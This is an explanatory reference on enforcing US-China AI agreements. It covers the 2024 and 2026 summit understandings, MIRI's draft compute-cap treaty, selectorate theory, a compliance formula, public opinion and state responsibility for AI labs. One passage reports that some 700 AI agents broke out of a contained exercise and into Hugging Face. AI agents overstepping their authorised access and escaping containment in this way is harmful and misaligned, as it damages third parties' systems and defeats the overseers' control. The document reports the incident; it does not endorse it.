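# Enforcing International AI Agreements When a Government's Interests Differ from Its Citizens'

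## What international AI agreements exist and whom they bind

Existing international AI agreements mostly state principles. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm and resolved to keep working on the problem together. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is legally binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cover national defence. No agreement between rival powers yet limits the capability of the AI systems they may build.

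Any such limit would depend on the United States and China, where most work on the most capable systems takes place. Between November 2024 and November 2026, their leaders reached three understandings about AI. None is a treaty, and the most recent is public only because an American official described it on television.

### States, regimes and promises

A *state* is the lasting legal person that joins an agreement, such as the United States of America or the People's Republic of China, and it keeps its obligations when its leaders change. Its *regime* is the people who hold power in it at a given time, together with those whose support keeps them there. The term is neutral here and applies to democracies as well as autocracies. The *population* is everyone who lives under that regime's decisions. A headline that says "China agreed" may mean that the Chinese state took on a legal duty, that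 Xi Jinping and the officials around him gave their word, or that the Chinese public accepted a limit.

A *treaty* is a written agreement between states under international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith and bars them from using domestic law to excuse a breach. A *political commitment* is a promise between governments without legal force, though a government that breaks one may lose trust or whatever the other side gave in return. To tell the two apart, lawyers look at a document's wording and circumstances, not just its title, for signs that the parties meant to bind themselves. Spoken assurances can also bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to one about Greenland that its foreign minister had given to a Danish diplomat. A cabinet member's summary, in an interview,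 of what two presidents said to each other is much weaker evidence of a binding commitment.

*Compliance* is behaviour that matches the agreement, whatever the reason for it. A government that never wanted to automate its nuclear launch orders complies with a promise not to, even though the promise didn't change its behaviour. *Verification* is checking whether a party complies. *Enforcement* is making violation less attractive, or compliance more attractive, so that parties comply. Verification isn't enough if no one is willing to punish the violations that inspectors find, and even a severe penalty deters little if no one can tell when to apply it. Both also require a promise precise enough for the two sides to recognise a breach, and most of the American and Chinese promises on AI are not that precise.

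### What the United States and China have promised each other

Chinese and American officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) reports that they talked about the technology's risks and global governance. The meeting had no significant results, though the essay *China and America Must Get Serious About AI Risk* counts the meeting itself as a step.

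The first substantive promise came that November in Lima, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That one sentence took more than a year to negotiate. According to the same essay, China distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it with the United States would expose a difference between China and Russia.

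The Lima statement is a political commitment. A government would breach it by adopting an arrangement under which an AI system could order a nuclear strike without a human decision. The wording is fairly clear on this, but outsiders could hardly observe a breach, since launch procedures are among a nuclear power's most closely held secrets. The wording also does not rule out a practice that many people would find just as alarming, in which a leader has only a few minutes to act on a machine's warning and recommendation but still formally makes the decision.

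*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the official dialogue then lapsed for more than two years. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart it; Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, drawing on Reuters, noted that diplomats and science officials had run the 2024 round, whereas trade negotiators were now coordinating the subject, and it expected the talks to lean towards export controls. The first session took place during trade consultations in the United States in September 2026, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. Trade teams meet often, which keeps the dialogue going, and the arrangement presumably also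 makes it easier to exchange a promise about AI for a concession on tariffs.

#### The incident channel and dialogue of September 2026

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own list of results. Item seven of eight in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and says the two sides will establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses nearly the same wording but calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence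 (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use that name. Mint reported that Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and China's list uses "AI".

*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it. The September texts on AI match much more closely, and the dispute over the name is harmless. The problem is that both governments left out important details. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) observed that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain.

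So the two governments would breach the September commitment if they never set up the channel or never held the talks, but not if they stayed silent about an actual incident. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists what a working version would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then both would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

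The choice between those two thresholds could affect whether one government notifies another of an incident. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was supposed to be a contained exercise. If the target had been a Chinese platform, Triolo's threshold would have called for a message to Beijing, but Chan's might not have. Under the September texts as they stand, Washington could have decided for itself whether to send one.

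Neither leader had asked for much more. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, but that principle is too broad for either side to verify. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quoted, thought the results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

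#### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

The next meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, had said before the meeting that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the meeting. Reports from the following days mention no agreed threshold or procedure.

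Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and to rule out autonomous AI in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Later in the interview he put it differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

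The two promises differ. Suppose an officer orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets. The later wording permits this because a human launched the operation, but the earlier wording seems to forbid it because it covers any military decision an AI system makes. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved".

VOA reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, so there is no text to settle the matter. China's public version is even vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". This wording does not specifically mention military decisions, so it is uncertain whether Beijing believes it promised what Bessent described. It is hard to name an act that both governments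 would have to call a breach, other than a war that a machine plainly started by itself.

Military planners on both sides have reasons to want the freedom this leaves them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American AI and drone forces (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent's wording would not obviously stop either programme.

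In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards, by Frudd's account, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes" without saying what they were. Competition over hardware continued. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips under a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

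### What a binding limit would contain

The most detailed draft of a binding agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, proposes that governments halt, possibly for decades, progress towards systems substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while existing AI stays in use.

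An Executive Council would govern the proposed agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members and room for others later. The council would have few members so that it could change the rules quickly. It would include both powers because an American pause alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. By the proposal's estimate, a pause by both countries without global enforcement would hold until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years.

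The central rule limits computation. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, its parameters, over and over against a huge body of data, and the total count of arithmetic steps is a rough measure of how large the effort was. For today's language models a common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

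where a token is a word or a piece of one in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. One with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24, a hundred times as much.

Under the draft, no one could start a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. In the example above, the smaller model would need approval and the larger one would be illegal. These limits are low enough that a developer could not lawfully repeat the training runs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues put at roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

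To make the limits checkable, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster of sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but only about 18 days to reach 10^22, the threshold for requiring approval. The cluster rule would therefore be much better at preventing violations of the ban than of the approval requirement.

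Counting operations has a further weakness, which the draft acknowledges, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Historically, the amount needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, then after a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP, at the bottom of the monitored range, would yield what takes 10^24 FLOP now. A single discovery could produce part of this gain at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This restriction is its most contentious element and by far the hardest to define. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to police that research, and on penalties that begin with diplomacy and sanctions.

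Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this is missing, and nothing the two presidents said in Shenzhen suggests that this has changed. The draft still shows what the existing promises lack. Under it, a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be a breach in either Texas or Guizhou, and neither government could argue that it had understood the number differently.

Governments would sign such an agreement, but laboratories train the models, so a violation would begin with a decision inside a laboratory. According to Triolo, even the modest incident channel depends on companies telling their own government what their systems have done. Citizens would neither sign the agreement nor train the models, yet they would forgo any benefits that a halt delays, live under monitoring powers that a government could abuse, and face the danger if another country cheated. This division of roles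 is an administrative problem when a regime wants roughly what its citizens want, but when their interests differ, the regime may keep a promise that harms citizens or break one that protects them. What could make the people in power, and the labs that answer to them, keep an agreement that serves the population better than it serves themselves?

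## When a ruling group's interests in AI differ from its citizens'

Leaders must stay in office to achieve their other goals, so what a government wants from an AI agreement depends partly on whose support keeps its leader in power. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) gives the full account of *selectorate theory*, a general model based on this observation. The theory describes every political system, from a military junta to a parliamentary democracy, with the same two numbers.

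### How selectorate theory works

In the model that Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) explain in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, a country's *selectorate* is the S residents who have a formal part in choosing its leader. To stay in office, the leader needs the support of at least W of them, and these supporters are the *winning coalition*. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine W. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members and the winning coalition a small group of powerful officials.

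The leader can spend her budget on *public goods*, such as national security or the rule of law, which benefit everyone, and on *private goods*, such as a monopoly licence or a bribe, which go only to people she picks. She keeps whatever she doesn't spend. A challenger offers a rival package, and the selectorate chooses between the two. The leader loses power only if she can no longer hold a winning coalition together and the challenger can assemble one.

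Suppose the budget is $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would give each resident a benefit worth $20. A leader who needs ten supporters can instead give each of them $100, which they would prefer. A leader who needs 100 supporters can give each only $10, so the supporters would prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each supporter. The size of the population doesn't affect this calculation. In a country of a million people, the public good would be worth $20 million in total, but the leader who needs ten supporters would still do better to divide the $1,000 among them.

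The size of the selectorate affects supporters' loyalty. A challenger can promise a supporter anything, but once in office he may build his coalition from other people. In the model, a defector's chance of joining that coalition is W/S. If a leader depends on ten officials out of a selectorate of 10,000, each has a one in 1,000 chance of receiving private goods under the next leader. They will stay loyal for a modest payment, and the leader can keep the rest. Where W is half of S, the chance is one in two, so defecting is less risky and the leader must spend more to prevent it.

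Protection from an AI disaster is a public good, since no government could reserve it for party donors or senior military officers. A data-centre contract, or an exclusive licence to sell AI models to ministries, is a private good. Most policies provide some of each. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of defence spending, which protects everyone but also enriches contractors, especially when the government awards contracts to cronies without open bidding. On this theory, a regime with a small coalition is likely to give up little for AI safety and to defend the AI projects that reward its insiders.

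Democratic leaders don't answer to everyone either. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the 2003 book's description of parliamentary systems in which the candidate with the most votes wins each district. With two parties, a prime minister needs the support of half the legislators, and each legislator needs about half the voters in one district, so the winning coalition is only about a quarter of the selectorate.

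### Criticisms of the theory

The book's statistical tests have held up badly. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, so a test has to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of the other things democracies have in common. To try to do this, the book replaced its democracy score with the part of the score that coalition size could not explain. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) showed that this method credits coalition size with all the variation that the two measures share, as if the test had left democracy out.

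Clarke and Stone then put the ordinary figures for democracy and national income back into the calculations. The estimated effect of coalition size on government spending changed from 2.32 to −4.47. Of the 70 estimates they rechecked, 28 lost statistical significance and another five became significant with the opposite sign. The book had estimated that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy compared with the smallest, which Clarke and Stone considered more than four times too high.

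Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the statistical point in their reply, *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, but defended the theory with new tests. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built a better measure of coalition size using data from V-Dem, a research project that rates political institutions around the world. The new measure generally predicted 30 measures of government policy better than eight common indicators of regime type did, even among non-democracies. This is stronger evidence than the book offered, although it comes from two of the theory's inventors.

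Selectorate theory implies that every Communist state should resemble North Korea, as Gallagher and Hanson (2013) point out in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*. China and Vietnam instead combined repression with rapid growth and large reductions in poverty. They attribute this mismatch to two of the model's assumptions. The model treats schools and roads as the same sort of good as free speech, so a ruler in it cannot supply roads while suppressing speech. It also assumes that everyone in the selectorate has the same preferences, so only the size of a coalition matters. In practice, a small coalition that wants economic growth governs differently from an equally small one that lives on bribes.

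The original model also left people outside the selectorate almost powerless, since all they could do was work less. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added the possibility of revolt in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. Leaders in this version either suppress public goods that help people organise, such as freedom of assembly, or supply more public goods to appease them. Their choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. Smith (2023) describes a version in which leaders also change the size of their coalitions, widening them if they mainly fear a revolt and shrinking them if they mainly fear a coup.

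*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* raises the more basic objection that the two groups are hard to identify in autocracies where formal rules for choosing a leader are missing or don't matter. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say with much confidence how many people Xi Jinping has to keep on his side.

There is also some doubt about the theory's implication that leaders last longest with a small coalition and a large selectorate. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, summarise research on 1789 to 2020 which found that regimes with larger and more varied support last longer, among autocracies as well as democracies. An otherwise average regime with one supporting social group had about a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in a given year, against less than 4 per cent for a regime with ten or more. These findings are about regimes rather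 than leaders, and a democracy can last for centuries while replacing its leader every few years, so they don't directly contradict the theory. But they do suggest that rulers who want their system to outlive them have a reason to please more people than they strictly need.

Given these problems, estimates of W and S are not a sound basis for predicting Chinese or American AI policy. Selectorate theory is more useful for asking whose support a leader needs. Gallagher and Hanson's criticism adds the question of what those particular people want.

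### What a negotiator can get accepted at home

A leader's supporters also limit what she can agree to abroad. Putnam (1988) described international bargaining as a *two-level game*, in which negotiators bargain with each other while each also seeks acceptance, or ratification, from the people at home whose approval or cooperation the deal requires. He called the set of deals that would pass at home a side's *win-set*. Two governments can agree only on deals that are in both win-sets.

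Ratification can be a formal vote, such as the two-thirds vote a treaty needs in the US Senate, but it doesn't have to be a vote or democratic. In 1930, the prevailing interpretation of Japan's constitution gave the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. Labour unions can in effect refuse to ratify an austerity programme by not cooperating with it. Trump and Xi's understandings on AI are not treaties, so they don't need the Senate's approval, but armed forces, security agencies and AI companies could still obstruct them.

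Putnam argued that the less people would lose without a deal, the fewer deals they will accept. A general in charge of autonomous weapons may lose nothing without an AI agreement, while a citizen who fears an accident may feel she would lose a great deal. A leader who depends mainly on the general will therefore accept fewer safety limits than one who depends on the citizen.

A small win-set makes agreement harder, but it can help a negotiator get better terms. During the talks over the Panama Canal, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the new treaty. A Chinese or American negotiator could similarly claim that their generals would never admit foreign inspectors, and the other side might have no way to check.

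The same uncertainty arises when a leader breaks an agreement. Putnam distinguishes *voluntary defection*, in which a leader chooses to break an agreement, from *involuntary defection*, in which opposition at home prevents her from carrying it out. A leader who defects voluntarily has an obvious reason to claim that her defection was involuntary.

Divisions at home sometimes make a deal easier. Putnam imagines two agreements, A and B. If 90 per cent of constituents would accept A but prefer no agreement to B, only A can pass. If 45 per cent would accept only A, 45 per cent only B, and 10 per cent either one, then either can pass with 55 per cent support. Divisions can also create allies across borders. Putnam suggested that German unions might welcome foreign pressure on their government to spend more. Americans who want stricter AI rules might likewise welcome a Chinese demand for them.

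### Which promises a regime has its own reason to keep

Whether the people around a leader will support an AI promise depends largely on whom a breach would hurt.

Some breaches would endanger rulers and citizens alike, such as one that let an AI system escape human control or one that let a machine's mistake start a war. Rulers also have a more selfish reason to prevent these outcomes, because they want to control AI themselves. The Lima statement of 2024, which left decisions about nuclear weapons to humans, in practice left them to the American and Chinese leaders and the people they trust. Both governments would probably honour it without outside enforcement. But this motive only gives a regime reason to keep AI obedient to itself, and an obedient system can still do citizens a great deal of harm.

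Other promises mainly protect citizens. A government that agreed not to identify protesters with AI would be giving up a useful tool, and a breach would harm the people it wanted to watch. Foreign governments would lose little from the breach, so they would have little reason to take on the burden of punishing it. A government is somewhat more likely to keep a promise to protect jobs, because unemployed people can vote against it or, where they can't vote, protest in numbers that frighten it.

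A breach of a limit on military AI would mainly hurt other states, so a regime and its citizens may both want to cheat if cheating makes their country stronger. Making the government more representative would not remove that temptation. The restraint has to come from the rival government, which has a strong incentive to look for violations and can respond by abandoning the limit too.

Many real commitments protect more than one of these groups. MIRI's draft agreement would cap the computation used to train an AI model. A secret training run above the cap might give a country better weapons and its police better surveillance, while exposing everyone to a greater risk of losing control of the AI. Whether the regime broke the cap would depend on how it weighed the danger to itself against the two advantages.

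### Whether rulers act on a danger they share

Enforcement matters even for the most dangerous kinds of AI. Rulers don't want to die in a catastrophe, which gives them some reason for restraint, but they may gain more than their citizens do from taking the risk. Suppose a training run has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise give its owner a lasting military advantage. A president and a shopkeeper face the same 1 per cent chance of death, but the president gets much more of the benefit, so he may accept odds that the shopkeeper would refuse.

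A leader's age can widen the gap between the leader's interests and the citizens'. In late 2026, Trump is 80 and Xi is 73. If violating an agreement brings immediate benefits and the danger is twenty years away, a leader of that age may give the danger little weight. Age matters less if the danger is only a few years away, or if the leader's younger supporters expect to live to see it.

A ruler may also not believe that AI is dangerous, or may consider another danger worse. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, have all argued that regulation could cost the United States its technological lead. Someone can accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and still make this argument, if they consider falling behind China the more pressing problem.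 A leader who expects the rival to build a dangerous system anyway may think that holding back would lose his country its advantage without making it safer. Verification could change his mind by giving him evidence that the rival was holding back too.

The claim fails most clearly for a leader who is about to lose power. Suppose he has a 10 per cent chance of staying in office if he keeps an AI agreement. Breaking it carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, but if he avoids the catastrophe, he has a 50 per cent chance of staying. Breaking the agreement therefore raises his chance of keeping power from 10 to 45 per cent (0.9 × 0.5). If he expects to be imprisoned or executed after losing office, a catastrophe would be little worse for him. Most citizens would be unharmed by a change of government, yet they would bear a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe to improve his chance of staying. Political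 scientists call the leader's behaviour *gambling for resurrection*. A democratic leader usually has less to fear from losing office, and so less reason to gamble.

Shared danger is therefore a good reason to expect a regime to comply when it would gain little by cheating, as with a ban on machines that could launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but a much weaker reason when complying means giving up a large advantage.

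### A simple condition for compliance

The argument so far can be written as a rough condition. It is this reference's own simplification and not an established result. A regime complies when

p × s × C + R ≥ G.

Here p is the chance that others detect and punish cheating, C is the harm the penalty does to the country, and s is the share of that harm the ruling group feels, from 0 to 1. R is the ruling group's reward for complying, and G is its gain from cheating. C, R and G can be in any unit, as long as all three use the same one.

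Take a gain from cheating of G = 10 and a penalty of C = 100, ten times as large.

| p | s | R | p × s × C + R | Does the regime comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | No |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | Yes, barely |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | Yes, barely |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | No |

With an even chance of punishment and no reward, a regime that feels the whole penalty complies, because its expected loss of 50 exceeds the 10 it would gain by cheating. A regime that feels a tenth of the penalty cheats, because its expected loss is only 5. The country suffers the same penalty in both cases. The dividing line is s = 0.2. Better inspection can make up for a lower s only down to 0.1. Below that, even certain punishment is too weak unless the penalty grows, more of it reaches the ruling group or a reward makes up the difference.

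G should include the harm that a breach does to the ruling group. Suppose a forbidden system would bring the group a benefit of 15, but the group thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that it would count as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 10, so G is only 5, and the regime in the table's second row would comply. If the group thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is 1 and G rises to 14, so the regime cheats. Harm to citizens affects G only if it leads to harm to the rulers, for example through an election or a revolt. G can also include an *audience cost*, the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public promise.

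False accusations weaken compliance too. If a regime risks punishment even when it keeps its word, only the additional risk from cheating deters it. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.3, the expected penalty is 15 and the regime complies. If it also faces a 30 per cent chance of punishment when it complies, cheating raises that chance by only 20 percentage points. The deterrent falls to 6, and the regime does better by cheating.

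The condition treats the ruling group as one person, leaves out future dealings between the two sides, and assumes that a regime that wants to comply can do so. Outsiders also could not measure s or G precisely. The condition is still useful for comparing proposals, because sanctions that look severe in national statistics may hardly affect the people who decide whether to cheat.

### What Americans and Chinese want from AI policy

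An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64 per cent of American adults think AI is developing too fast, 27 per cent think the pace is about right and 8 per cent think it is too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

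CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it, but that most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. In June 2026, 43 per cent of Americans considered it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, and another 34 per cent somewhat important, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). When Change Research asked 1,741 registered voters in February to choose between rules and leading in AI, they consistently preferred rules, even if the country might lose its lead as a result.

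Someone who wants slower development and also wants to stay ahead of China can have both only if China slows down too. An enforceable agreement could be one way to achieve that, but these respondents might not support one, since many may not trust China to keep it. In a May survey of 1,000 people by the advocacy group American Compass (2026), the share who called China a rival or adversary exceeded the share who called it an ally or potential partner by 62 percentage points among Republicans and 24 among Democrats.

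Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". In the October poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Republicans are closer to his position, though they are divided. About half of them think AI is developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats. Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans but only 34 per cent of Democrats considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Selectorate theory would suggest that a president who depends mainly on Republican voters can disagree with the wider public without losing the support he needs.

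Voters who dislike their government's AI policy may also have no reason to vote against the government unless another party takes a clearly different position. The Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI.

Evidence about Chinese opinion is narrower, and some of it is old. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published a survey of Chinese students in which 7.49 per cent believed that AI's harms could outweigh its benefits and 12.46 per cent were neutral or uncertain. Its article also cites a 2022 Ipsos survey, conducted before ChatGPT's release, in which 78 per cent of Chinese respondents but 35 per cent of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks. These figures don't establish what Chinese citizens would think of an international limit, because students are not typical of the population and people can expect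 AI to do more good than harm while still wanting stricter rules or slower development.

China's government has been more willing than the current US administration to call for international rules. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang urged countries to form a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The July 2026 edition includes a Chinese call for warning systems and for preventing risks beyond human control. MIRI wants an international agreement and chose these statements as encouraging signs, so they are not a balanced sample of Chinese policy.

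China's domestic rules are better evidence, because they impose duties on companies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes mandatory registration and testing for AI models, and considers China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. It adds that they have not dramatically slowed innovation. But the rules don't show that the government would accept foreign limits, because a regime has its own reasons to inspect AI models at home, including control over their political content.

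The American government thus appears less cautious about AI than its public, while China's government may be more cautious than the Chinese public. The comparison for China is doubtful because there are few surveys, and because people who fear punishment may give pollsters the answer the authorities want or decline to take part. A general question about AI's benefits is probably safer to answer honestly than one about Xi, but criticizing AI may still feel risky once the government has made it a national priority.

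Researchers sometimes use a *list experiment* to get around this fear. They divide respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, and the second sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "The government is developing AI too carelessly." Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the researchers estimate that 40 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. If only 15 per cent agree when asked directly, the 25-point gap is a rough measure of self-censorship.

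In a list experiment, people who say they agree with all four statements reveal that they hold the sensitive opinion, so anxious respondents may still lower their count. The estimate is also less precise than one from a direct question, so it needs a larger sample. And the method measures only opinions that people already hold. If censorship has kept news of AI accidents or layoffs from them, they may honestly report a confidence that they would lose if they knew more.

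The Chinese leadership faces much the same difficulty. It can commission surveys that foreigners never see, but respondents have even more reason to be careful when the state asks the questions.

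## How a government's promise reaches the labs it directs

A regime may want to keep a promise about AI and still fail, because the people who made the promise do not train the models. The rough condition for compliance in the last section left this out. A president's instructions reach engineers through a ministry, often a local government, and a company's managers, all with their own interests. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, the difficulty of getting someone with different interests and better information to carry out instructions.

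The severity of the problem depends partly on the government's power over the lab. A *state-directed lab* is an AI developer whose important decisions a government can order or block, whether or not the state owns it. A private American company can fit that description, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did in June 2026.

### When a lab's conduct counts as the state's

Under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a government can't use domestic law to excuse a breach, even if it has no legal power at home to do what it promised. If the United States ratified a treaty that required it to enforce a cap on training, but Congress never gave any agency the power to do so, the United States would be in breach, whatever its courts said about the limits of presidential authority. Article 46 makes one narrow exception, for a state whose consent plainly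 violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. These rules don't cover the Lima statement or the Shenzhen understanding, because neither is a treaty.

Article 27 doesn't settle whose acts can put a state in breach. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, covered this in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which lawyers generally treat as customary law, binding on states without a treaty. Private people's acts normally don't count as the state's, but Article 8 makes an exception when they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice read "control" narrowly in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court held that this did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. The United States would have needed effective control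 of the operations in which the abuses took place.

A forbidden training run that a private company starts on its own initiative is not the state's act. It is the state's act if a minister told the company to start it, even though the company is private and training a model is not a government function.

Many Chinese firms have a Communist Party committee. The committee's presence alone probably wouldn't satisfy Article 8, just as money and training didn't in the Nicaragua case. An instruction that the committee passed from the country's leadership to the firm's managers would satisfy it, but a foreign government would rarely see that instruction.

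The Commission's commentary treats even a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises governmental authority or the state uses its ownership to bring about the particular result. The same would apply to a lab owned by a Gulf state's investment fund.

A military research institute is different because it is an organ of the state. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its organs do in an official capacity, even when they disobey orders. The commentary's leading example is the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible even though the officers had far exceeded their authority. An army lab that exceeded a training cap against orders would also put its state in breach.

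These rules give a government a reason to instruct its labs as little as possible, because it then has less to answer for. Negotiators can remove this incentive by making each state promise a result. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. A similar clause in an AI agreement would make a company's secret training run a breach by its home state, without anyone having to prove who ordered it.

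### What the Commerce Department ordered in June 2026

The American government's power over its labs was mostly a matter of speculation until the summer of 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

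At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. His department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Lutnick told the company to apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person "wherever located". He also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's report, which News Times carried as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

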